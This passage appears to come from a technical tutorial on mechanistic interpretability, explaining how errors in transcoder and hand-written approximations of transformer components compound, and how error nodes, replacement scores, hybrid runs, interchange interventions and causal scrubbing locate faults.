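The split counts only what a component contributes directly to the logits. The previous-token head contributes only 0.1 this way, but the copying and suppressing heads both depend on the mark it leaves at B's position. If they contribute nothing without that mark, zeroing the previous-token head lowers the logit difference from 2.0 to 0.2. The head's total effect is then 1.8, of which 1.7 passes through the two later heads.

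The same thing happens with errors. Suppose someone writes a better program with a separate previous-token step, and that step sometimes marks the wrong position. The table would then show large gaps for the copying and suppressing heads, even if the rules for those heads were perfect. To find the faulty rule, we have to separate the error a component introduces from the error already in its input.

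### True inputs and replaced inputs

Write f for a component and g for its replacement. Let x be the stream that the component reads in the model, and x̂ the stream that the replacement reads when approximations have also taken the place of everything before it. Then

f(x) − g(x̂) = [f(x) − g(x)] + [g(x) − g(x̂)]

The first bracket is the local error, which we measure by giving the replacement its true input. The "reconstruction error" reported in papers is usually this local error. The second bracket is the inherited error, which appears only when the replacements run together.

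The local errors alone don't predict the error of the whole approximation. Small errors can add up quickly. If two steps are each right on 90% of inputs when given true inputs, and they fail independently, the pair is right on 81%. Twenty such steps together are right on only 12%. But real errors may fall on the same inputs, cancel, or end up in parts of the residual stream that don't affect later components.

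The design of the approximation affects how much error passes from early components to later ones. Hayes and colleagues' programs take only the text as input, so a mistake in an early head can't change where a later programmed head attends, but it can still change what that head copies.

Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, measured both kinds of error in FLUX.1[schnell], a transformer that generates an image from a text prompt by removing noise in four steps. Its early blocks keep the text and the image in separate streams, each with its own MLP. Mazur and colleagues trained a transcoder for each MLP in the first 16 blocks, 32 in all. With true inputs, the transcoders' squared error was 4% to 30% of the variance of the MLP's output in the image stream, and 0.1% to 1.1% in the text stream.

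They then replaced all 32 MLPs at once, for all four steps, and generated images for 512 prompts. The final latents, the compressed representations that the system decodes into images, had an average cosine similarity of 0.784 with the original model's latents and a mean squared error of 0.479. The new images kept the overall composition and style of the originals but differed in textures, small objects and sharp edges. Mazur and colleagues consider this close enough for studying circuits.

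If the two latents have about the same length, a cosine of 0.784 means that the squared distance between them is about 43% of their squared length. That is more than the local error of any single transcoder, even though the 41 later blocks ran unchanged. The two figures are on different scales, so the comparison suggests that errors accumulated but doesn't measure by how much. A cleaner test would replace the MLPs one at a time and then together, and score every run on the final latent.

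A second experiment shows the accumulation more directly. Mazur and colleagues recorded each transcoder's error on a given prompt and added it back, so that the modified network should have matched the original exactly. The remaining differences came only from rounding in the computer's arithmetic. They still grew from block to block, and their effect on the final latent depended on how much computation followed:

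| Step at which the modified network ran | Mean cosine similarity | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9854 | 0.025 |
| Second | 0.9982 | 0.0031 |
| Third | 0.9997 | 0.00054 |
| Fourth | 1.0000 | 0.000079 |

When the modified network ran first, three more passes through the original model could amplify the rounding errors. The final squared error was about 300 times as large as when it ran last.

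### Transcoders and error nodes

Adding the error back is part of an accounting method that Anthropic published in 2025, in *Circuit Tracing*. The method uses a cross-layer transcoder, which consists of units called features. Each feature reads the stream at one layer and becomes active if what it reads matches its encoder vector strongly enough. It then writes to the outputs of the MLP at that layer and at every later layer. If aᵐ lists the feature activations at layer m, the reconstruction of the MLP output at layer ℓ is

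ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W(m→ℓ) aᵐ, summed over all layers m up to ℓ

A transcoder is trained to minimise the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on active features, which keeps few of them active at once. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer research model had 10 million features, of which about 88 were active on an average token, and its normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5%. Although the average error at each layer was modest, replacing all the MLPs with the transcoder changed the model's top answer on half of the test prompts. These prompts were harder than average, because the researchers used only tokens that the model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.

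To study the model on one prompt despite this gap, the researchers build a local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt and record the attention weights, the layer normalisation divisors, and the difference between each MLP's output and its reconstruction. They then hold the attention weights and divisors fixed and add the differences, called error nodes, to the transcoder's output. Error nodes influence later parts of the computation, but the graph does not show what produces them.

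With the attention weights and divisors fixed, features affect one another linearly. The input to feature t, before its threshold, is a plain sum over the earlier nodes s that feed it:

hₜ = Σₛ aₛ wₛₜ

Here aₛ is the activity of node s and wₛₜ is the strength of its connection to t. This is the same additive split as before, applied at every feature as well as at the logits. The resulting attribution graph can therefore show indirect effects, which a table of direct contributions omits.

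On the prompt it was built for, the local replacement model's logits match the original's exactly, however bad the transcoder is. Even if every feature were deleted, the match would be exact, because the error nodes would contain the whole MLP outputs. An approximation can include a correction that stays the same on every input, such as a constant added to a head's output, but it can't include an error node, because computing one requires running the original model first.

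The exact match doesn't extend to nearby inputs either. *Circuit Tracing* compares the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and diverges further away. When the researchers made the same small change to the internal activity of the replacement model and the original transformer, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies grew substantially over the following layers.

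### Measuring how much the error nodes supply

Since the outputs always match, the useful question is how much of the match the error nodes provide. *Circuit Tracing* calculates this in three steps:

1. Take the absolute value of every connection, and scale the connections into each node so that they sum to 1. Call the resulting matrix A.
2. Add up the strengths of all paths between each pair of nodes, B = A + A² + A³ + …, which equals (I − A)⁻¹ − I.
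3. Read each node's influence on the output from the output's row of B. If there are several output tokens, average their rows, weighted by probability.

Every path traced back from the output ends at either a token embedding or an error node. The replacement score is the share that ends at embeddings:

replacement = influence of embeddings / (influence of embeddings + influence of error nodes)

*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) describes it as the fraction of paths from input to output that pass entirely through features. The other score, completeness, looks at one step at a time. If εₙ is the share of node n's input that comes from error nodes, and wₙ is the node's influence on the output (1 for the output itself), then

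completeness = Σₙ wₙ (1 − εₙ) / Σₙ wₙ

Completeness gives partial credit to a path that starts at an error node and continues through features. The replacement score gives it none. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone", *Circuit Tracing* reports:

| Type of transcoder | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
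| Separate transcoder for each layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The two types explain nearly the same share of each step but very different shares of whole paths. Path length probably accounts for most of the difference. If 80% of the input at every step comes from features or embeddings, the share of n-step paths that avoid error nodes is 0.8ⁿ. On a different prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate ones. If the share at every step equalled the completeness score in the table, those lengths would give replacement scores of about 0.60 (0.80²·³) and 0.40 (0.78³·⁷), close to the reported values. A drawback of the shorter paths is that a cross-layer feature can skip steps that the model takes.

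The same scores can show how much is lost by simplifying an explanation. When researchers prune a graph, they count the removed nodes as errors. In a graph for an invented acronym, completeness fell from 0.87 with 236 nodes to 0.70 with 55 and 0.58 with 27.

Scores with the same name aren't always comparable. An open-source library, *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, computes such graphs for other models, and the website Neuronpedia displays them. According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), only features that someone has grouped raise Neuronpedia's version of both scores. An active feature that nobody has grouped therefore lowers the score on Neuronpedia but raises it under Anthropic's definition.

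Error nodes can also be unevenly distributed. In an example from *Circuit Tracing*, Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses a request for malware that is written in scrambled letters. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so the graph can't show what triggered the refusal. *What is the functional role of SAE errors* argues that such black boxes defeat the purpose of looking for an interpretable circuit. In the image model, Mazur and colleagues found that features supplied 84% of the input to the text features they traced, but only 46% of the input to the image features. Error nodes supplied 30% of the input to the image features, though part of that 30% came from features they had not traced further back.

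### Error nodes for hand-written components

The accounting works for any component whose output we can compare with the model's. For a program that stands in for a head, the error node is the head's true output minus the program's output. In the toy example, the embedding and the copying rule contribute 0.2 and 0.8 to the logit difference. The error nodes contribute 0.1 for the previous-token head, 1.6 for the copying head and −0.7 for the suppressing head. Adding all five contributions gives exactly the model's logit difference of 2.0.

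The absolute contributions add up to 3.4. The copying rule reads the tokens directly, so the embeddings account for 1.0 of that, giving a replacement score of 29%. Completeness is 43%, because the copying rule's own inputs contain no errors. A program with no rules for any of the heads would also reach exactly 2.0 with its error nodes, but its replacement score would be 6%.

The replacement score can rise when a component's contribution is far too large. This matters more for hand-written rules than for transcoders, whose training keeps their outputs near the right size. If the copying rule contributed 24 instead of 0.8, its error node would be −21.6 and the logit difference would still be 2.0, but the replacement score would rise to 24.2 / 46.6, or 52%. This happens because the score uses the absolute value of each contribution, even when an error node cancels most of it. *Circuit Tracing*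 mentions setting negative connections to zero as an alternative to taking absolute values. That would be worse here, since it would ignore the −21.6 and give a score above 99%. The component gaps should therefore appear alongside the graph scores.

It also matters which parts of the model can have error nodes. Anthropic's graphs take the attention weights from the model and don't explain them. On the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph shows that the answer "Sally" comes from the earlier "Sally". It doesn't show that the model attended to that token because the word before it was "Aunt". The toy model works the same way and has no MLPs, so its graph would contain no error nodes and get a perfect replacement score without explaining how any head finds B. A program that predicts attention weights is a stronger claim about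 the model. Testing it requires putting the error node on the head's whole output, so that attending to the wrong token counts as an error.

### When a smaller reconstruction error doesn't help

Reconstruction error weights all directions in the residual stream equally, but the model's output depends on some directions more than others. If e is the error in a component's output, its direct effect on the logit difference is (u_B − u_C) · e. A large error perpendicular to u_B − u_C has no direct effect, and it has no indirect effect either if no later component depends on the error's direction. A much smaller error along u_B − u_C can change the answer. One approximation can therefore have a larger reconstruction error than another and still match the model's output more closely.

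Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found this in practice. They compared transcoders with a simpler approximation, which keeps an MLP's most active neurons on each token and sets the rest to zero. Neurons in the models they studied can be positive or negative, so they treated each sign as a separate feature. They measured two things:

- **Reconstruction** is the fraction of variance in the MLP's output that the approximation fails to explain.
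- **Replacement** is the KL divergence from the model when approximations replace the MLPs.

In Google's Gemma 3 4B, the pruned neurons at first had an unexplained variance above 1, meaning that a constant equal to the average output would have been a better reconstruction. Shabalin and Piotrowski then passed the pruned output through a trained linear map. The KL divergence fell below that of the transcoders, but the reconstruction error remained substantially higher than theirs. Adding more trainable terms improved the reconstruction further but not the KL divergence. The pattern was the same in other models.

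The comparison favours the neurons, because the linear map was trained to reduce KL divergence as well as reconstruction error. Pruned neurons might not beat transcoders tuned in the same way. Still, the result shows that reconstruction error is a poor guide to which approximation will reproduce the model's output.

Graph scores can also disagree with KL divergence. On 30 prompts, with roughly 10 to 100 active features per token, one family of transcoders, but not another, had higher replacement scores than the pruned neurons despite a worse KL divergence. Shabalin and Piotrowski class the graph's replacement score as a measure of reconstruction, despite its name, because it depends on the error at each layer rather than the output of a network run without corrections. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* reports a milder mismatch for sparse autoencoders,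 which reconstruct a model's activity from a few active features. One design had a slightly higher reconstruction error per token than another (0.167 against 0.162), but better graph scores when the features had to explain whole turns of a conversation.

### Comparing local slopes

A replacement that matches a component exactly at one input can still respond wrongly when that input changes. For example, suppose the component is f(x) = 2x and its replacement is g(x) = 3 − x. Both give 2 when x is 1. If an earlier error moves x to 1.1, the component would give 2.2, but the replacement gives 1.9.

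An MLP has many inputs and outputs, so its local slopes form a matrix called the Jacobian. The entry Jᵢⱼ is the rate at which output i changes as input j changes. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the Jacobian J of an MLP with the Jacobian K of its transcoder by treating each matrix as one long list of numbers and taking the cosine similarity:

alignment = Σ JᵢⱼKᵢⱼ / √( Σ Jᵢⱼ² × Σ Kᵢⱼ² )

At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the alignment was about 0.3, where 1 means the two matrices have the same pattern of slopes. The pruned neurons matched or outperformed the transcoder across the later layers, without any trained correction.

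Shabalin and Piotrowski traced most of the transcoder's alignment to what they call neuron features, whose encoder and decoder closely match those of a single MLP neuron. At this layer, these features make up about 9% of the transcoder's features but 64% of its activity. The neuron features alone gave an alignment of about 0.3, the same as the full transcoder, while all the other features together gave about 0.05. So the other features may help reconstruct the MLP's output, but they capture little of how the MLP responds to small changes.

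Transcoder features can still be useful for description. In a test with 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature responded most strongly to the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, while neurons almost never did. It's less clear that the MLP computes anything corresponding to these features. In one of the training set-ups, the encoders of the non-neuron features stayed fairly close to their random starting values, with a median cosine similarity of 0.48. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a related result that sparse autoencoders whose feature directions could barely move from their random starting values scored almost as well as fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

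The slopes also help explain why local errors are a poor guide to the whole network's error. For a small upstream error, the inherited part, g(x) − g(x̂), is approximately K(x − x̂), whereas the real MLP's output would have changed by about J(x − x̂). When J and K are poorly aligned, the replacement can amplify errors that the MLP would have damped, or the reverse. The approximation holds only for small changes, and Shabalin and Piotrowski did not test how well the transcoders respond to larger interventions.

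## Finding where the two computations diverge

A direct way to find a fault in an approximation is to run hybrids, in which the approximation does part of the computation and the model does the rest. If a hybrid agrees with the model, the fault is probably not in the part the approximation handled.

### Hybrid runs and bisection

The first step is to match each variable in the approximation to a place in the model, such as one head's output at one token position. This requires one function that reads the variable's value from the model's activations and another that turns a value back into a vector the model's later layers can use. Huang and colleagues' copying program has a variable for the previous token, which would correspond to the output of a first-layer head. The two-rule program for the toy model has no such variable, so it has no value to pass to the model's second layer. The earliest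 place to compare this program with the model is therefore after the copying head.

Next, let hybrid k use the approximation for the first k layers and the model for the rest. Hybrid 0 is the model itself, and the last hybrid is the approximation alone. If these two disagree, the gap must appear somewhere in between, and a researcher can find it by repeatedly halving the range. Suppose a 12-layer model and its approximation differ by 0.3 nats of KL divergence, and we count anything above 0.1 as a gap:

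| Run | Layers replaced | KL divergence | Where the gap must appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–6 | 0.02 | Layers 7–12 |
| 2 | 1–9 | 0.31 | Layers 7–9 |
| 3 | 1–7 | 0.03 | Layers 8–9 |
| 4 | 1–8 | 0.29 | Layer 8 |

Repeatedly halving the range of layers takes four runs instead of eleven. It always finds a layer where the gap crosses the threshold, but there may be others, because a later replacement can cancel an earlier one's error, so the gap can vanish and later reappear. If the gap grows by 0.025 nats at every layer, the layer where it passes 0.1 is no worse than its neighbours. If the model is small, it's worth running every hybrid and plotting the results.

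A sharp rise in disagreement at layer 8 may come from an error in that layer's rule or from errors carried over from layers 1 to 7. To find out which, the researcher can replace only the transformer's layer 8 with the rule. The disagreement will remain only if the rule is wrong. The researcher can then replace one head at a time within the layer, and finally split the head that causes the disagreement into its parts.

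### Splitting the copying head

In the toy model, the copying head accounts for 1.6 of the gap in the logit difference between B and C. The error could come from the program's attention weight or from what it copies. The model's head puts a weight of 0.8 on B, and B contributes 3.0 per unit of weight. The program puts a weight of 0.5 on B, and B contributes 1.6 per unit. In both, the remaining weight falls on a token that contributes nothing.

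| Version of the copying rule | Weight | Contribution per unit | Total | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.80 | – |
| With the model's weight | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.28 | 0.48 |
| With the model's contribution | 0.5 | 3.0 | 1.50 | 0.70 |
| With both | 0.8 | 3.0 | 2.40 | 1.60 |

The two separate corrections add up to 1.18. The other 0.42 is the product of the two errors, 0.3 × 1.4, so it can't be attributed to either one alone.

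How much of the error we attribute to each part therefore depends on the order of the swaps. Correcting the weight first attributes 0.48 to the weight and 1.12 to the contribution. Correcting the contribution first attributes 0.70 to the contribution and 0.90 to the weight. In both cases, the part we correct second appears to be the larger source of error. Averaging over the two orders, which gives the Shapley value from game theory, attributes 0.69 to the weight and 0.91 to the contribution. The average is a reasonable convention, but it is more informative to report 0.48 for correcting the weight alone, 0.70 for correcting the contribution alone, and the remaining 0.42 that is removed only when both are corrected.

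Starting from the model gives different numbers. Putting the program's weight into the model's head creates a gap of 0.90, and putting in the program's contribution creates a gap of 1.12. These add up to 2.02, which is more than the whole gap. In this example, changing one part at a time overstates the gap when we start from the model and understates it when we start from the program.

A formula in *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (Asiaee, 2026) separates these effects for any number of replacements within one layer. If δ lists the changes that the replacements make, the expected rise in loss is approximately

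risk = average of ( g · δ + ½ δᵀ H δ )

where g is the slope of the loss with respect to each replaced value and H is the matrix of its curvatures. The off-diagonal entries of H describe how pairs of replacements interact. If we apply the formula to the copying head's contribution instead of a loss, it gives −0.90 − 1.12 + 0.42 = −1.60, which is exact here because the contribution is a simple product.

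Ignoring the off-diagonal entries greatly reduces computation because each replacement gets its own score, but it can make the approximation less accurate. In a small image classifier, Asiaee replaced half the units in a layer with constants, choosing each replacement as if it were the only one. The KL divergence from the original classifier was 0.71, and recomputing the scores during the process lowered it to 0.60. The formula also applies to only one layer or block at a time. If we make replacements in several layers, we have to record the activations again after each one and rescore the later layers, because their inputs have changed.

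### Checking steps singly and cumulatively

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver*, turned comparisons like these into a set of formal tests. Their model, a two-layer transformer, determines whether any assignment of true and false to a puzzle's variables satisfies all its clauses, such as "x₀ or x₁" and "x₁ or not x₂". Each puzzle had ten clauses and at most five variables, and so at most 32 possible assignments. The model was right on 99.76% of new puzzles.

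The extracted program has three steps. The first layer parses the text into clauses. In the second layer, 34 MLP neurons each respond to formulas that certain assignments satisfy. The output layer answers "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is active.

To count as a mechanistic interpretation, a program has to pass four tests at every step, each with an error rate of at most ε:

| Axiom | What the program computes | What has to match | Failure it detects |
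|---|---|---|---|
| Component equivalence | One step, from values read off the model | The model's next intermediate value | A wrong rule at that step |
| Prefix equivalence | Every step so far, from the original input | The model's intermediate value at that point | Small errors that compound |
| Component replaceability | One step, with the model doing the rest | The model's final output | An error or loss of information that later layers are sensitive to |
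| Prefix replaceability | Every step so far, with the model doing the rest | The model's final output | Compounded errors that reach the output |

Prefix replaceability is the hybrid run described above. Palumbo and colleagues point out that a well-known analysis of a model for modular addition checked each step separately but not cumulatively, so it could have missed compounding errors.

They wrote two versions of the second step. In the simple version, each neuron has a list of assignments and is active if the formula is true under any of them. But satisfying certain assignments made some neurons less active, which a list can't express, so the other version uses decision trees. The measured error rates, as 95% upper limits, were:

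| Step | Intermediate value, one step | Intermediate value, cumulative | Output, one step | Output, cumulative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parse clauses | 0.004% | 0.004% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Evaluate, simple lists | 30.9% | 30.9% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Evaluate, decision trees | 18.2% | 18.2% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Combine the results | 0.4% | 0.3% or 1.3% | 0.4% | 0.3% or 1.3% |

The parsing step has no errors at all on the test set when we read the clauses off the model, yet replacing it changes 4.2% of answers. The translation back into vectors loses something that the second layer uses. It gives the final token its average value and ignores any attention that one clause pays to earlier ones. (The perfect score also depends on treating "x₀ or x₁" and "x₁ or x₀" as the same clause. If the order has to match, the error rate is 84.9%, but the second layer hardly cares about the order.)

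In the evaluation step, the simple lists are wrong about the neurons on nearly a third of formulas, but they reproduce the output slightly better than the decision trees do. Someone who tested only outputs would choose the lists and miss these errors. The errors probably do so little harm because the neurons overlap. One active neuron is enough for the answer "satisfiable", so a mistake about another neuron often doesn't change the output.

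Replacing more steps can also shrink the gap. In these figures, the hybrid disagrees with the model on 4.2% of puzzles with one step replaced, but on 1.3% or less with two. The program's second step uses only the clauses, so it doesn't need the information that the model's second layer is missing when only one step is replaced.

The low output errors also depend on how Palumbo and colleagues write the program's results back into the model. They set every active neuron to 2, although they count a neuron as active above 0.5. Without this amplification, the cumulative output error was 13.5% for the lists and 24.9% for the trees. The program specifies which neurons are active but not how strongly, and the model's answer evidently depends on both.

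### Interchange interventions

Hybrid runs keep to one input at a time. An interchange intervention combines two, which tests whether a part of the model carries the information that the approximation assigns to it:

1. Choose a base input and a source input.
2. Run the model on the source and record the activation at the place matched to the variable.
3. Run the model on the base, but overwrite that place with the recorded activation.
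4. Make the same swap in the approximation, using the variable's value on the source.
5. Compare the two outputs.

The share of swaps after which the top answers match is the interchange-intervention accuracy.

In the toy model, take "A B … A" as the base and "A C … A" as the source, and swap the copying head's output. Assume that the head favours C on the source as strongly as it favours B on the base. The logit difference between B and C then changes like this:

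| | Model | Program | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the swap | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| After the swap | 0.2 + 0.1 − 2.4 − 0.7 = −2.8 | 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 | −2.2 |

The transformer and the approximation now both give C as their top answer, so the swap counts as a success, but the gap between their logits has more than doubled. The suppressing head still pushes B down while the copying head now pushes C up, so the two errors add instead of cancelling. The logits after each swap are therefore worth recording along with the top answers.

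Asiaee gives a bound that connects the two. Let D be the average squared distance between the model's and the approximation's logits after a swap, and suppose the model's top logit always leads the next by at least γ. Then

interchange-intervention accuracy ≥ 1 − 4D / γ²

With a lead of at least 4 and D of 0.2, accuracy must be at least 95%. If the model's top two answers are nearly tied, even tiny errors can change which one ranks first, so no bound of this kind helps.

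A swap can also fail because the model contains the proposed structure somewhere the researcher didn't test. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* calls this a clear limitation of the method.

### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by an AI safety organisation, makes many swaps at once and gives a single score for a whole hypothesis. An interchange intervention usually changes the answer and checks that it changes as predicted. Causal scrubbing makes only swaps that should be harmless if the hypothesis is true. It works backwards from the output:

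1. State which components matter and which feature of the input each one depends on.
2. Pick a reference input. Its correct answer is the one used to calculate the loss.
3. For each component that matters, pick a random input that has the same value of the relevant feature as the reference.
4. For the components that supposedly don't matter, pick any input at random.
5. Repeat the process for the components that feed into each important one, matching their inputs to the input just picked for it.
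6. Compute the output from this patchwork, and average the loss over many repetitions.

In the toy model, we might hypothesize that the previous-token head's output at B's position depends only on the token before B. We could then replace that output with the head's output at the same position in any other text that has an A just before it. If the loss rises, the later heads were also using something else in the original output.

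Each route through the model gets its own inputs, so a component that feeds into several others may run many times on different texts. In the worst case, the amount of computation grows exponentially with the size of the hypothesis. The method also needs enough data to find matching inputs. And if two features nearly always occur together, it can't be used to determine which of them a component detects.

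### A bracket checker

Redwood Research first tried the method on a three-layer transformer that decides whether a string of up to 40 brackets is balanced, with 99.99% accuracy on random strings. Earlier work suggested that the model checks whether the numbers of opening and closing brackets are equal, and whether the opening brackets ever outnumber the closing ones when the string is read from right to left. Two attention heads seemed to output the result of the first check, and a third the result of the second.

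This hypothesis recovered 88% of the loss. A plot showed that one of the counting heads signalled "unbalanced" for many strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and that these strings began with a closing bracket. Adding a check of the first bracket to the hypothesis raised the loss recovered to 93%. The 88% figure alone would not have revealed the mistake, because the counting test is right about most strings.

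Adding more detail lowered the score and showed which parts of the explanation were weak:

| What the hypothesis specifies | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| Which heads report which test, including the first bracket | 93% |
| Also how the counting heads get their information | 88% |
| Instead, that the third head checks every position separately | 77% |
| The same, with a more accurate account of the first-layer head | 84% |
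| Both details together | 72% |

Splitting the loss by answer helps to explain the 77%: most of the increase in loss was on balanced strings. The third head signals "unbalanced" if it detects a problem at any position, and the test draws a different random string for each position. With up to 40 draws, at least one is likely to cause a false alarm. The better account of the first-layer head, in which it pays some attention to earlier brackets as well as later ones, removed some of these false alarms.

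The 72% score looks high because it is measured against a shuffled-label baseline with a loss of 4.30. It corresponds to a loss of 1.22, which is worse than the 0.57 from always giving "unbalanced" a probability of 74%, the share of unbalanced strings. One of the method's authors later admitted to being confused about what such percentages mean. To find faults, though, it's enough to compare the scores of two hypotheses that differ in one claim.

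Even that comparison can mislead. When the researchers added claims about how the MLPs compute the test at each position, the score rose from 77% to 84%, although a more specific hypothesis allows more swaps and should normally score lower. They attribute the rise to drawing correlated parts from separate inputs, which can average out noise that would otherwise have hurt performance.

### Induction heads

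In the second case, *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tested the standard account of induction in a two-layer model with eight attention heads per layer. It used web text ending in tokens after which induction is often helpful. The model's loss on this text was 0.160, and replacing the two induction heads' outputs with outputs from unrelated text raised it to 0.213. Scores are given as fractions of this 0.053 difference.

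On the standard account, an induction head's query comes from the current token, its key from the previous-token head, and its value from the token it copies. The researchers tested these claims separately and then together, and revised them four times:

| Hypothesis | Query | Key | Value | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adds the average effect of all first-layer heads on the relevant token | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
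| Lets the query and key use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Also runs four first-layer heads unaltered for the query and key | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Replaces three of those heads, in the query only, with a simple rule | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

When the claims were scored separately, the one about the query was weakest. One reason is that the model seems to match more than one token. Given "D-urs-ley … D-urs", it can use the repeated "D" as well as the repeated "urs". The other big improvement came from first-layer heads that attend to every earlier copy of the current token. Their attention varies from text to text, so an average describes it badly, but their output is nearly the same as if they attended only to the current token.

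The last row uses that fact. Its score is lower than the row above, but it makes a more specific claim, since running a head unaltered says nothing about what the head does. To test the simple rule, the researchers split each of the three heads into an estimate and a remainder:

head's output = output under the rule + (head's output − output under the rule)

The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* recommends rewriting a component's output as an approximation plus a remainder, or error node. This can be done for any component, so it is useful for testing hand-written programs. The approximation is computed on the real text, and the remainder is taken from another text. Taking the remainder from the real text would guarantee a perfect match, but with a remainder from another text, the outputs match only if the errors contain nothing that the model needs.

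### When errors cancel

*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* shows that a false hypothesis can get a perfect score. In one example, the task is to add up a list of numbers whose last entry is always 1 or −1. The model computes the correct sum and then adds 2, so its error is always 2. The false hypothesis is that the model ignores the last entry.

To test this, causal scrubbing replaces the last entry with one from another list. Half the time the entry stays the same and the error is still 2. A quarter of the time, −1 replaces 1 and the error falls to 0. In the remaining quarter, 1 replaces −1 and the error rises to 4. The average error remains 2, so the hypothesis appears to explain everything. This kind of cancellation is more likely when the model is bad at its task, because a swap has more room to improve the answer by accident.

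Several remedies came up in the discussion of the post. Looking at the loss on each input would reveal the 0s and 4s, and researchers at Redwood had already started doing this. Comparing the altered outputs with the model's own outputs, instead of with the correct answers, would also expose the problem here, because the average difference is 1 when it should be 0. However, hypotheses would then also have to account for the model's noise.

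Another suggestion was to use the most damaging swaps that the hypothesis allows instead of random ones. In this example, that would raise the average error from 2 to 3. But a worst case is a poorer measure of how wrong a hypothesis is overall.

Comparing outputs can miss errors that cancel inside the model. If we raised the toy program's copying rule from 0.8 to 1.8, its logit difference on "A B … A" would match the model's exactly, even though the program has no suppressing head. Only the interchange with "A C … A" would expose the error, since the program would give −1.6 and the model −2.8. The interchange seems to me the better response when the aim is to locate a fault, because it changes the conditions under which the errors cancel.

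### Heads that cover for each other

All these tests change something and look for an effect, so they have trouble when one component can back up another. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) argues that such counterfactual tests don't properly capture cases in which several causes are each sufficient for the same effect. If two heads both find B and the model needs only one, replacing either head alone with a wrong rule does no harm, so the fault appears only when we replace both together.

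Other heads may also compensate for a replacement, as the backup heads in GPT-2 small do. According to DeepMind's *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a head's direct contribution to the logits is therefore much less closely related to the effect of removing it than one might expect.

We can check whether later heads are compensating for the replaced head by replacing it again while holding all later heads at their outputs from the undisturbed model. For example, replacing the head might lower its direct contribution to the logit difference by 1.6 while the logit difference falls by only 1.0. If the logit difference falls by the full 1.6 once the later heads are fixed, those heads had been making up the other 0.6.

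### Common causes and their signs

Most disagreements have one of a few causes, and the tests above can usually tell them apart:

| Cause | Typical signs | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Missing component | A gap remains after every rule in the program gets the model's values | Restore the model's other components one at a time |
| Wrong rule | Wrong intermediate values even with true inputs, often on one kind of text | Check the step alone, and group the errors by type of input |
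| Wrong strength | The right token gets the boost, but the size is wrong by a similar factor on most inputs | Correct the weight and the contribution separately, then together |
| Layer normalisation | The components' gaps don't add up to the total | Hold the divisors at the model's values |
| Compensating heads | Replacements do little harm singly but a lot together | Replace heads in groups, and fix the outputs of later heads |

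Layer normalisation is a sensible place to start, because a changed divisor can make correct rules look wrong, and holding the divisors fixed takes only one extra run.

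## Checking whether the same outputs come from the same mechanism

Hybrid runs and swaps reveal a fault only where the approximation's values differ from the model's, so they would miss an approximation that computes the right values at every layer by a different method. Šekrst and Geld (2026) make a similar point in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* about cross-layer transcoders, which researchers usually judge by whether the outputs match.

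Whether the mechanisms match matters most when the inputs change, because two different mechanisms can agree on every input tested so far and disagree on new ones.

Matching the model layer by layer rules out more mechanisms than matching only its final output. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares this to sorting algorithms. Many of them return the same list, but two that also had the same memory contents after every step would probably be the same algorithm. A transcoder that reproduces each layer's output can differ from the model only in how it computes that output, but Olah's toy model shows that it can still use a different mechanism within a layer.

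### A transcoder that stores a data point

The network in Olah's example has one layer, which takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values. It needs two ReLU neurons per entry:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

In the training data, each entry is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data finds the same two features per entry. Olah then made a fraction of the training examples identical, all equal to the point p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). With 5% of the data repeated in this way, the transcoder learned an extra feature, which adds this to the output:

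p × ReLU(λ p·x − b)

Suppose λ is 1 and b is 2. When the input is p, p·x is 3, so the feature has a value of 1 and writes (1, 1, 1, 0, …), which is the right answer. When only one entry is 1 and the others are zero, p·x is 1 and the feature is inactive. Olah calls this a datapoint feature. The original layer has no such feature, because it handles each entry separately on every input, including p.

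A datapoint feature forms only if the data contain a repeated point, p, and the training penalises active features. The penalty favours this feature because it handles p with one active feature instead of three. When Olah varied the amount of repetition and the strength of the penalty, their product determined whether datapoint features appeared. The ordinary features for the first three entries also changed so that they no longer responded to p.

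To detect these features, Olah measures how much better a feature explains p as a whole than it explains any one of the three entries. If the feature writes the vector w when the input is p, its memorisation score is

m = ReLU( w·p̂ − max(w₁, w₂, w₃) )

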